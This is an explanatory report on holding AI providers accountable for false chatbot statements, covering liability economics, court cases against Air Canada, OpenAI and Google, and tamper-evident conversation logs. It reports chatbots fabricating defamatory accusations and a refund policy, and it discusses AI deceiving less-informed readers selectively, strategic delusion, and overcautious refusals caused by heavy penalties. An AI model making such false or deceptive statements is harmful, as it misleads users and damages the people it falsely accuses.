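# Logging, agent identifiers and output traceability as means of accountability for false AI statements

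## Accountability for false statements, and what AI changes

Accountability for false statements means the legal, social and commercial consequences that a speaker faces for saying something untrue. Among people, it depends on speakers having a name, a reputation and usually some money, and on listeners remembering who told them what. A chatbot has no name, reputation or money in the usual sense. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives this difference as one reason to hold AI systems to higher standards of truthfulness than people.

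Developers could meet such a standard by building systems that do not make false statements. Another approach is to restore the missing accountability through logs of conversations, identifiers for AI agents, and technical means of tracing text to the system that produced it. These measures serve *ex post accountability*, which means finding, judging and penalising a false statement after a system has made it. An *ex ante honesty rule* applies earlier, requiring developers to build, train or certify a system so that it never makes the false statement.

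In an AI system, the *model* is the trained network that generates text, and a *model version* is one set of its weights, the numbers that training produced. The *provider* is the organisation that develops the system or offers it under its own name. A *deployer* runs the system for users or uses it in a business, as when an airline builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. Deployers often write a *system prompt*, which gives the model instructions before the user's first message and which the user normally does not see. An *instance* is one running use of the system, roughly a single chat session or a single running agent. An *agent* is a system that can act, for example by sending email, as well as answer, and its *operator* is the person who sets it up and directs it. A false statement may come from the weights, the system prompt, or a web page that one instance read,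 and a different party may be to blame in each case.

### What restrains human liars

People lie much less than they could. Evans and colleagues explain this using four forces that the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig described in 1998 as regulating behaviour: law, social norms, the market, and the "physical architecture" that makes some actions impossible.

Law punishes falsehood only in certain settings, among them defamation, perjury, false advertising and fraud. Norms apply more widely, because people think worse of a liar even where no statute applies. The market deters lying less obviously, by making it hard to pay others to lie on one's behalf. Any of them may turn whistleblower, and a company that wants to deceive its customers on a large scale needs many employees to go along. Those employees also have reason to refuse, because a court may hold them personally liable alongside the firm.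 Architecture matters only indirectly, by limiting which lies people will believe, since listeners soon reject a false claim they can check by looking out of the window.

### Why the restraints weaken

Many laws against falsehood require that the speaker intended to deceive, or at least had some view of what the listener would believe. Nobody has a settled account of what either would mean for a language model. A person who deliberately causes a system to lie can still be liable, and one who failed to prevent harmful lying might be liable for negligence. But in both cases the law penalises someone who did not choose the words, and Evans and colleagues think this indirection might weaken its force. Their worry is strongest for offences that require intent, such as fraud. It is weaker where carelessness is enough for liability, and plaintiffs have already brought defamation claims over chatbot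 output.

Reputation has a similar gap. An AI system may not care what people think of it, and an instance may not exist long enough to have a reputation. Censure would have to fall on the deployer instead, but outsiders may not know who the deployer is, and a known deployer that instructed the system to lie can claim the falsehood was an accident. Records cannot give an instance a reputation to protect, but they look most promising for these two problems, which are both about evidence. A stored system prompt, for example, would often show whether the deployer gave the instruction.

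In the market, anyone who can afford a platform, the code and the computing power could use automation to produce lies in bulk without human accomplices, leaving nobody to blow the whistle. A conversation log could in principle provide some of the evidence a whistleblower would, since it records what happened inside the company. But the company whose conduct is in question usually holds the log, so the evidence may not come out as it would when a whistleblower chooses to come forward.

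Evans and colleagues suggest that only the fourth force is largely unchanged, except for a system's statements about itself, which a listener has little way to check.

Scale also affects how easily people notice a lie. When one person writes an article for millions of readers, they all see the same words, and any expert among them can object. A conversational system can address each reader separately. Evans and colleagues point out that it could tell the false version to those who know least about a subject and the true version to those who know most, so the people best able to recognize the lie would not see it.

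These claims rest on argument, without measurements. The argument dates from the GPT-3 period, when machine-written text was still fairly rare, and it is worded cautiously throughout (the forces "could" weaken). It does identify which parts of human accountability are missing for AI, and a record could replace some of them more fully than others.

### Honest, truthful, negligent

Evans and colleagues distinguish honesty from truthfulness, which are near synonyms in everyday speech. A system is *honest* if it believes every statement it makes, and *truthful* if every statement it makes is true. They also call a system *undeluded* if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs will state falsehoods in good faith.

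They prefer to base standards on truthfulness, for three reasons. First, it is unclear what beliefs, if any, to ascribe to a given AI system, and a developer who wanted room to deceive could build a system too opaque for anyone to tell. Second, responsibility can get lost between components. If a company's spokesperson repeats something that she believes but her colleagues know to be false, the company has arguably lied although she has not. A network of interacting AI systems could likewise produce a falsehood with no identifiable speaker who disbelieved it. Third, training that rewards both honesty and a useful falsehood may push a system into believing the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion.

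The choice between honesty and truthfulness as the standard matters a great deal for record-keeping. An adjudicator can use a transcript to check whether a system's statements were true, but not to settle what the system believed. When accountability relies on logs after the fact, it is therefore mostly accountability for truthfulness, whatever the original argument for honesty.

AI systems cannot be perfectly truthful, so Evans and colleagues propose that they avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Whether a statement qualifies depends on the information the system had, how well contemporary AI can understand the topic, and the field's standard of evidence, but not on why the system made the statement. Under this standard, an adjudicator does not have to investigate motive or harm. Investigating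 harm would mean tracing consequences well beyond the conversation, and would miss victims who never learn that they were deceived.

Responsibility then depends on what caused the falsehood. The developer is responsible for a system that does not robustly aim to say true things. The deployer (the paper's word is "principal") is responsible for instructions that make the system less truthful. If the system relied on an outside source that it had good reason to trust, the falsehood was probably not negligent, and nobody should be held liable. To decide which case applies, an adjudicator needs the disputed sentence, the system prompt and whatever material was in the instance's context at the time.

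### Certification and adjudication

Two institutions could apply such a standard. A certifier examines a system before release and decides whether it is truthful enough. An adjudicator takes up statements that a released system has already made. Evans and colleagues set out what each would need and what could go wrong:

| | Certification | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Comprehensive access to the system before deployment | Records of statements and their context |
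| Technical ability | Assessing the truthfulness of a whole system | Assessing negligent falsehoods in large numbers |
| Wider conditions | Certified systems get different treatment from uncertified ones | Many statements are open to challenge, and someone can punish violations |
| Institutional capacity | A guarantee that the deployed system is the one that passed | Means of gathering local evidence on a disputed statement |
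| Chief dangers | Certifiers hold back new designs they cannot evaluate; someone abuses the process to demand "brainwashed" systems | Poor rulings stifle original ideas; political interests use the process to censor individual claims |

The paper proposes recording everything that AI systems say, with appropriate context, so that an adjudicator can examine any statement that someone challenges. Software might do part or all of the evaluation, which would lower the cost and avoid having people read private conversations. Recording everything people say would require constant surveillance, which the paper says would probably be socially unacceptable.

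Evans and colleagues present this logging proposal as a way to check whether AI systems comply with truthfulness standards, not as a substitute for those standards. It appears in their list of reasons why high standards would be less burdensome for AI than for humans. They say the standards could rest on certification, adjudication or both, and they see a case for both because each has blind spots. A certificate is of little use if the deployer later changes the system, and an adjudicator sees only the cases someone brings forward. They also suggest a further body that would test deployed systems by trying to elicit falsehoods, much as consumer organisations test products, and report any it found to the adjudicators.

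Developers might eventually build systems that *cannot* fall below the standard, even when the deployer tells them to lie. This form of ex ante control has no ex post counterpart. The software itself would enforce the standard, an example of what Lessig calls architecture, so enforcement would not depend on anyone detecting a violation. The paper acknowledges that nobody knew how to build such a system when it was published.

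Later writers disagree about whether regulation in advance or accountability afterwards needs more attention. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that ex ante approaches have dominated the discussion of responsible AI, although no list of risks can anticipate harms that emerge only in real use. It adds that scholars have neglected who is responsible afterwards and what counts as fair compensation. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) collects arguments for regulating in advance. Matthew Scherer argues that AI may be hard to control once developed but is no harder than anything else to direct beforehand. Margot Kaminski reports the argument that AI harms may be latent, so there is not yet an injury to sue over. Both sides have a point about false statements, since no rule-maker can list every false sentence ahead of time, and a person who has believed one does not know there is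 anything to complain about.

### When penalties after the harm are enough

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that decide whether to prevent harm by rule or penalise it afterwards: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay in full for the harm, whether it might escape suit, and what each system costs to administer. Liability works well when someone notices the harm, the victim can find the injurer, and the injurer can pay for it.

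The reasoning is easiest to follow in the companion model, which Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked out formally. A party can spend an amount x on care, and more care lowers the chance A(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society wants the party to minimise x + A(x) × h. But suppose victims sue only with probability q, and the party owns assets worth y. Then the party will minimise

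x + A(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. If h is 100, y is 60 and victims sue half the time, the party behaves as if the harm were 30. It takes the right amount of care only when suit is certain and its assets cover the harm.

Regulation avoids that dilution because every party must meet the required level of care before it may operate. Its weakness is that the regulator cannot see how much harm each party might do, so it sets one standard for everybody, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Shavell derives three results from these two weaknesses. Liability alone is best when suit is certain and assets are sufficient. If q or y is very low, regulation alone is best and liability adds nothing. In between, the best policy uses both, and the regulatory standard can typically be somewhat lower than it would be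 without liability.

When the model is applied to AI statements, logs and identifiers raise q. The model suggests that better records would justify a less demanding honesty rule over the middle range, but would justify dropping the rule only where detection is close to certain and the speaker's backer is solvent. The comparison is too favorable to regulation, since the model assumes that parties can and do comply with the standard, and the technical means of complying with a truthfulness standard are themselves uncertain.

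Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, observes that liability has an advantage when victims naturally see how the harm came about, because it draws on what they know. Someone who has read a plausible falsehood, unlike someone hit by a car, may not realize it. Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives. When the harm to each person is smaller than the cost of suing, nobody sues, even if a precaution costing a hundredth of the harm would have prevented it. Many false statements by chatbots probably do small harms like this, scattered across many people.

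### Five links between a falsehood and a penalty

The single probability q hides several separate events. In the economics of crime, Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, already distinguished the discovery of an offence from the apprehension and conviction of the offender. For a false statement by an AI system it helps to separate five:

1. Someone records the statement, with enough context to interpret it.
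2. Someone notices that it is false.
3. An investigator attributes it to a model, a set of instructions, an instance and a responsible person or organisation.
4. A court, regulator or other adjudicator judges that party culpable.
5. The claimant or the authority collects the penalty.

Each link has a probability, conditional on the links before it, and the product of the five is p, the chance that a given falsehood ends in a penalty someone actually pays. Let g be what the deployer gains from the falsehood and S the size of the penalty. A deployer that weighs only expected gains and losses will hold back if

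p × S ≥ g, or equivalently S ≥ g / p.

The gain g can come from carelessness as well as deliberate deceit. For a careless deployer, g is the money it saves by not testing the system or correcting its errors. S can include damages, fines and lost customers.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula, and none is an estimate of real conditions.

| Assumed probabilities | p | Penalty needed |
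|---|---|---|
| All five links at 0.9 | 0.59 | about 1.7 × g |
| Noticing at 0.05, the other four at 0.9 | 0.033 | about 30 × g |
| Noticing at 0.05, the other four certain | 0.05 | 20 × g |
| Noticing at 0.10, the other four at 0.9 | 0.066 | about 15 × g |

With five fairly reliable links, about four falsehoods in ten still go unpunished, but a moderately larger penalty can offset this. If people notice only one falsehood in twenty, the required penalty rises to about thirty times the gain. The third row weakens the case for relying on logging. Perfect records, perfect attribution, an infallible court and guaranteed payment together lower the multiple only from 30 to 20, while doubling the share of falsehoods that people notice lowers it to 15. Logs help with noticing only if a person or program checks them for false statements.

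Shavell's corresponding rule for damages is that if an injurer is held liable with probability q, a court should award 1/q times the harm, so that expected damages equal the harm. His rule starts from the victim's loss and the one above from the deployer's gain, but the multiplier is the same. Whether companies respond to such incentives as the formula assumes is an empirical question.

Multiplying the figures for each link treats the links as more independent than they are. A deployer that expects its logs to be used against it has a reason to keep poor ones, and if a missing record ends the case, the easiest defence is to record nothing. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for liability rules on AI agents, would remove that advantage by treating inadequate logging, records that could be altered without a trace, and selectively kept logs as evidence of a design defect. These failures could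 also shift the burden of proof to the party best placed to preserve the record, so a failure at the first link would strengthen the fourth.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and partly because responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. A log can show which system produced a statement without settling which of these parties is at fault.

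A legislature also cannot simply raise S until the inequality holds. Courts make mistakes, and when a mistaken finding costs thirty times the gain, a careful deployer will over-protect itself. For AI speech, this would probably mean systems that refuse harmless questions or add too many caveats to each answer. A deployer also cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a falsehood earns a company $10,000 and p is 0.033. The penalty would have to be about $300,000 to deter it. If the company has only $100,000, its expected loss is around $3,300 however large the judgment, so lying is still profitable.

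Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds it in AI legal advice, a business whose whole product is statements. The providers are often young companies with little money, and many limit their liability in their terms of service. Their customers tend to be people who could not afford a lawyer and would now need one to sue. Shavell lists the usual responses to injurers who cannot pay: minimum asset requirements, safety regulation, criminal liability, and vicarious liability, which makes a second party pay if it has some control over the first. When a small deployer runs someone else's model, that second party might be the model's provider, but only if a claimant can show whose model it was.

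## Lawsuits over recorded chatbot falsehoods

In the best-known lawsuits over chatbot falsehoods, claimants have not had to work out whose system produced the words, because they appeared on the defendant's own website or in its own product. Somebody also kept a copy, so the cases show fairly clearly how a record affects a case when attribution is easy. A passenger with a single screenshot won about 800 Canadian dollars from an airline. A radio host had a full, time-stamped transcript but lost on every ground, partly because of the transcript. Two cases against Google, one in Delaware and one in Munich, were still unresolved in the summer of 2026.

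### What one screenshot proved

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its support chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page where Air Canada stated that customers could not claim the rate after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket out for $794.98 and, a few days later, a ticket back for $845.38. Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November and emailed the airline over the winter to ask for a partial refund.

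British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and there was no oral hearing. The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

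The screenshot was almost enough on its own to show that the statement was misleading. Moffatt emailed it to the airline in February 2023, and a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Other records supported the claim that Moffatt had relied on the statement. Moffatt asked by telephone what the discount would be, applied well within the 90 days, and kept pressing for a refund on the terms the chatbot gave.

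Rivers's reasoning on negligence is short. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on its site, but did not explain why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it was running, and nobody examined how the airline had tested the chatbot, what instructions the chatbot had, or who had supplied it.

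Air Canada also argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". Press accounts often attribute that wording to the airline, but it is Rivers's own. He held that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on the site, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

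The airline's failure to produce documents weakened its case in two ways. It relied on the terms of its tariff without producing them, so that defence failed. It also denied Moffatt's figure for the bereavement fare without offering another, and Rivers drew an adverse inference, meaning he assumed that the evidence the airline held back would not have helped it. *Acting with AI* proposes that poor logs count against the party that should have kept them, and the tribunal had already applied much the same principle to ordinary documents.

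Rivers awarded $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Shavell's worry that nobody sues over small harms did not apply here, because suing cost $125 and needed no lawyer. A cheap forum may improve accountability for minor falsehoods as much as a better log would. But an $812 award matters little to an airline unless many other misled passengers also claim.

### What the rest of the transcript contained

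Mark Walters hosts nationally syndicated American radio programmes about gun rights. In May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group with which both men had ties. The summary included a fabricated accusation that Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

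Walters gave the court part of the exchange between Riehl and ChatGPT, and OpenAI (2023) drew on all of it in its motion to dismiss. When Riehl first pasted in a link to the complaint, ChatGPT answered that it could not access the internet or read documents and that he should consult a lawyer. He tried several other approaches, asking about files in the same folder and about news reports, and ChatGPT answered that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, well before the lawsuit. After ChatGPT produced the false summary, Riehl asked whether any of it was real and then wrote that it did not match the document. The motion also reproduced the warnings on OpenAI's login page and home screen and the line about inaccurate information beneath the text box, and it quoted the terms of use that make users responsible for checking output.

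OpenAI selected these passages, but they are less one-sided than its argument that Riehl never took the output as a statement of fact. Riehl asked whether the text was real or fabricated, so he does not seem to have been quite sure. ChatGPT repeated the falsehood in its reply, describing the document as a genuine complaint against Walters, and Riehl pasted that reply back to dispute it.

The log's time stamps also showed that the exchange took place on 3 May, not 4 May as Walters's complaint stated. On 4 May Walters and Riehl each tried the prompt again, within minutes of each other, and ChatGPT did not mention Walters in either session. In Riehl's, it described a different lawsuit with different parties. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so rerunning the prompt could not show what ChatGPT had written the day before. OpenAI could cite both sessions because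 it held the logs.

On 19 May 2025 the court granted summary judgment to OpenAI, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's three grounds at length.

The court held first that the output had no defamatory meaning. A statement is defamatory only if a reader could take it as fact, so the court considered how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the output. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction, he had seen repeated warnings, and the lawsuit was filed after the model's knowledge cutoff. He also did not believe the accusation, and he established that it was false within about 90 minutes.

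Walters also failed to show fault. He had no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have followed. He argued that releasing a product known to invent things was negligent in itself. The court replied that this would be strict liability, under which a defendant is liable however careful it was, and that no developer could then operate a large language model. The court also classed Walters as a public figure, who under American law must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts against such errors, and Walters did not rebut this. The test may favour large companies. According to Eric Goldman's blog, OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged it, while smaller developers might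 struggle to meet that standard.

The last ground was damages. Walters conceded in his deposition that he had suffered no actual harm. He could not seek punitive damages because he had never made the retraction request that Georgia requires. The law sometimes presumes damages without proof of loss, but on a matter of public concern, he would also have had to prove actual malice.

The complete record helped OpenAI because defamation depends on how a statement affects its reader, and a chat log preserves the reader's side of the conversation. Riehl typed his doubts into the chat, whereas a newspaper reader's doubts would have gone unrecorded. To show fault, Walters needed evidence such as how OpenAI tested the system or what it knew about this kind of error. The log held almost none of this evidence, which would be in the company's development records.

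The same transcript would probably count against the system under Evans and colleagues' standard of negligent falsehood, which does not require that a reader believed the statement. ChatGPT had correctly said that it could not open the document before it produced a summary of it. The warnings that excused OpenAI in a defamation suit are close to proof that the system could have given a better answer.

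### A chatbot's account of its own programming

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 outputs from Google's AI products between 14 August and 17 October, including fabricated accusations of sexual assault, an invented criminal record, and a false claim that he took part in the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. Google does not argue that any of them is true.

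On 24 July 2026, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, a judge takes the complaint's factual allegations as true and asks only whether the claimant could conceivably win. Delaware courts require only that the allegations be possible, whereas federal courts require them to be plausible, as the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy explains in its account of the ruling, *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026). The judge therefore did not decide whether Starbuck's allegations about Google's conduct are true.

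Starbuck's first difficulty was showing publication, meaning that someone other than him had received the statements, because a chatbot's answer normally appears on one person's screen. He alleged that his children and colleagues had received them and that two unnamed people had approached him about output from Google's AI. He also relied on a chatbot answer that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google objected that he could not call the system a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on its output. Adams answered that she could not, at this stage, infer that the system's output was always false. It was possible that the system tracked its users and had counted them correctly, and that Starbuck had not manipulated it into giving that answer.

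Adams took the same approach to actual malice. According to the complaint, the chatbot had described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagreed with politically. Google blamed manipulative prompts. Adams did not rule out that the system could review its own programming and had described it accurately. She called the theory sensational but left it open to re-examination after discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, identifies this way of proving actual malice as the suit's unusual feature.

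These statements are weak evidence of what Google did. A chatbot's description of its own design is another output of the same system, which can invent a seven-digit figure just as it can invent a criminal conviction. The opinion cites no evidence that the system had access to user counts or to decisions by Google's executives. The statements did help Starbuck survive the motion to dismiss and reach discovery, where he can ask for better records. Google's conversation logs, if it has kept them, could show directly who received which statement.

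Starbuck's other, more conventional evidence of malice is that he had complained to Google. He did so publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and corresponded with an employee about it. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 he sent written notices that reached Google's legal department, and all 22 outputs came after them. The court did not have the letters, but Adams thought it possible that they identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for policing the system, who then did nothing. Starbuck will eventually have to prove something like that, because proving actual malice against a company requires proving the state of mind of the particular people responsible for the publication. A conversation log cannot show what those people knew or thought, so he would need records of who read the letters and what they did next.

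The earlier complaints concerned Bard, a chatbot that Google later merged into Gemini. Google treats the two as separate, while Adams acknowledged that they might share a design. So the court may have to decide whether a company's knowledge of errors in one model version counts as knowledge about the next.

The claim could still fail. At trial, Starbuck must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, and his lawyer accepted that the two people who approached Starbuck would have to be named and questioned under oath. Fox News' *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck notches major legal win against Google* (2026) reports that his claims of emotional distress will also proceed to discovery. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot's false claim about the Capitol riot but dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's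 AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

### AI Overviews as Google's own statements

A German court reached a much firmer conclusion two months earlier, on a claim that did not require fault. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a Munich publishing house's name. That search produced an AI Overview, a machine-written summary of web pages, above the ordinary results. It answered yes, the company was known for dubious practices, and listed the features of the supposed scam and what victims should do. The overview had mixed in information about unrelated businesses, and the first source it listed, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

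The publisher and a subsidiary sent Google a warning letter on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich I granted most of the interim injunction they had asked for (LG München I, 2026).

Their only records were emails with copies of the overviews attached and a printout of a full results page. The court found this sufficient for interim relief and did not decide whether Google was entitled to plead ignorance of what its own search page had displayed. A provider that logged its overviews would find it hard to make that plea.

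The main dispute was over whose statement the overview was. German law treats search engines leniently because they list other people's pages and cannot vet them all. LG München I held that an overview is different because it evaluates the results in its own words and under its own headings, and this one made claims that no linked page contained. The court attributed the statements to Google because Google chose to offer the system and alone controls its algorithms. Google could also have checked them without contacting anyone, by comparing the overview with the pages it drew on. The court added that if Google were liable only for obvious violations, nobody would be liable for the rest, because the victims could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusation.

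The same argument appears in American law. Section 230 (47 U.S.C. § 230) protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) argues that this protection does not cover an AI company, because the company's own program composes the accusation. In a traditional case, the victim can at least in theory sue whoever wrote the post, but if AI companies were immune, the victim of a chatbot's invention would have nobody to sue. Google's motion in the Starbuck case disputed publication, malice and damages rather than relying on Section 230, and assumed for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory.

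The Munich claim succeeded without proof of fault because it sought only to stop the statements. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction, but the publishers receive no compensation for the past. The court granted the injunction even though Google argued that there was no danger of repetition because the overview had already changed. The newer text warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Enforcing the injunction will depend on someone running searches and saving the results.

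The ruling may be overturned. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in June that Google had challenged it, and according to Xpert.Digital, Google disagrees with the ruling and plans to appeal. German courts have also not settled on one approach. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) discusses the judgment alongside one that a Berlin court issued only days later. The law firm SKW Schwarz compared the Munich judgment with another German ruling and found that the courts took different approaches, although both considered whether the output was the provider's own statement.

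### Records, fault and harm across the cases

| | Moffatt | Walters | Starbuck (motion to dismiss) | Munich (interim injunction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Customer's screenshot and emails | Provider's full, time-stamped log | 22 dated outputs; recipients mostly unidentified | Saved copies and a printout |
| Attribution | Company answers for its whole website | OpenAI's product, though it denied "publishing" the text | Google's products | Google's own statement |
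| Fault | Negligence | Neither negligence nor actual malice | Actual malice alleged, not yet proved | Not required |
| Reliance or belief | Customer bought tickets on the advice | Reader did not believe it | Proof of belief not required in Delaware | Court saw no reason for users to double-check |
| Harm | $650.88 | None, as the plaintiff conceded | Emotional distress alleged | Damage to business reputation |
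| Result | $812.02 | Judgment for OpenAI | Case continues | Ban on repetition |

All the claimants had some record of the words, but the outcomes track what else each had to prove much more closely than the quality of that record. The claimant with the thinnest record won, while the one with the fullest lost. The Munich case required little more than proof that the statements were untrue, damaging and Google's own. Moffatt had to show carelessness, and did so against an opponent that offered almost no evidence. Walters and Starbuck have the heaviest burden because they are public figures: they must prove what particular people at a company knew about a sentence generated by a chatbot.

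Four cases are too few to support a general rule, and they are unrepresentative because they exclude falsehoods that nobody noticed. Each case began when someone with a reason to care came across the falsehood. Moffatt discovered the error when the airline refused to pay, and Walters, according to OpenAI, heard about it from Riehl.

A private person with provable losses would test the law better. In *Murray v. Alphabet*, which moved to a federal court in May 2026, a Utah man alleges that an AI Overview invented sex-crime accusations against him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again* (2026) quotes the complaint, which includes screenshots of the overview and describes lost clients, cancelled contracts and strangers confronting him in shops. If he can prove that, the case would have the harm that Walters lacked. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* likewise advises claimants' lawyers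 to gather proof of real-world harm, other people's reliance, repeated errors and notice to the company. A saved conversation may provide evidence of the errors, but evidence of harm mostly has to come from outside the chat.

### How far a disclaimer should protect the provider

Almost every chatbot carries a warning that it can make mistakes, so the legal effect of that warning may matter more than the quality of any log. Providers can reasonably argue that language models produce some false statements however carefully a company builds them, and that a warning lets readers decide how much checking a particular use needs. Riehl roughly followed the warnings, and no harm resulted. Under the Georgia court's reasoning, nobody could offer such a model if a known tendency to err were enough for liability.

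A standing notice covers every sentence equally, so it doesn't help a reader tell which answer is false, and it costs the provider nothing to display. Eric Goldman's blog concludes that lawsuits of this kind are pointless if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability. A disclaimer that always worked would bring the chance of a finding of fault, one of the five links between a falsehood and a penalty, close to zero. If that chance were 0.02 and the other four links were each at 0.9 (again, invented numbers), the penalty would have to be about 76 times what the company gained from the falsehood, and perfect logging would reduce that only to about 69.

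Defamation also harms someone outside the conversation. Walters had accepted OpenAI's terms of use, but a person who has never used a chatbot can lose clients over its answer.

LG München I rejected Google's argument that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court held that the chance to disprove a statement by further research does not normally excuse whoever made it, and compared the overview to a magazine cover that people read without opening the magazine. It added that the summary would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link. Rivers had given Air Canada a similar answer about the correct page that the chatbot linked to.

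The Walters judgment need not mean that any warning is enough, although Mondaq reads it nearly that way. The court was considering a reader who knew how the product tended to behave, had received specific messages that it could not open the document in question, and disbelieved the result. A later court could give weight to warnings like those and very little to a line of small print, in which case it would need to know what was on the user's screen. Adams refused to consider Google's disclaimers at this stage partly because nothing before her showed which warnings had appeared to which users. A provider that wants to rely on its warnings therefore has a reason to log them along with the answers.

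Notice offers a more promising limit. A general warning may cover errors that nobody has spotted, but it is a poor excuse for one that somebody has reported. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that a company could be liable even under the actual-malice standard if it learns that its software regularly produces a particular falsehood about someone and doesn't take prompt and reasonable steps to stop it. The Munich court considered a rule that would require providers to check a statement only after a complaint, and found that Google had received a complaint and still had not checked. Dated records would be valuable under such a rule, because a complaint followed by the same output is evidence that the provider knew about the falsehood. But the rule would not help people harmed before the first complaint, and it would be hard to apply to systems that rarely repeat themselves exactly. Starbuck's 22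 outputs contain many different accusations, and a letter about one invented conviction may not count as notice of the next.

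## Conversation records that cannot be altered unnoticed

The tribunal in the Air Canada case and the court in Munich both relied on copies that a claimant had saved. Neither decision depended on whether the copies were genuine, but another case might. Anyone can edit a screenshot, and exported text is even easier to change. A share link usually opens a page on the provider's server, which the provider can alter. Often only the provider has the complete history, so a court that wants the whole exchange has to trust a company it may hold liable.

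Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, propose a way to check a conversation without that trust. They cite three American cases that already involve chatbot records. In *United States v. Rinderknecht*, an affidavit used the defendant's questions to ChatGPT to infer his intent. The plaintiffs in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI* submitted conversations as evidence that the products were defective. According to Xing and colleagues, such records are authenticated through seized devices, later admissions, or an assumption that the platform did not alter its logs. Their system, the Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT), replaces these with four well-established cryptographic tools.

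### Hashes, chains, trees and signatures

A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. VCT uses SHA-256, a standard hash function whose output is 32 bytes, written as 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so changing one letter gives an unrelated result. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who has kept only the hash of a long document can therefore tell later whether the document has changed.

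A *hash chain* makes each entry depend on the one before it. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether she can return a sofa, and it answers "Yes, within 30 days". She then asks whether collection is free, and it answers "Yes". Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for "joined to", with invented four-character hashes, the chain is:

h₁ = H(0000 ‖ first question ‖ "Yes, within 30 days") = a41f

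h₂ = H(a41f ‖ second question ‖ "Yes") = 7c08

The second entry contains a41f, the hash of the first. If the shop later changes the first answer to "No", the first entry's hash becomes, say, e95b, which does not match the a41f in the second entry. The shop could fix the mismatch by writing e95b into the second entry, but that would change the second entry's hash, which would no longer match the 7c08 that the customer saved. If she saved nothing, the shop can recompute the whole chain and leave no trace. A chain protects a record only if the last hash is stored somewhere the record-keeper cannot change it.

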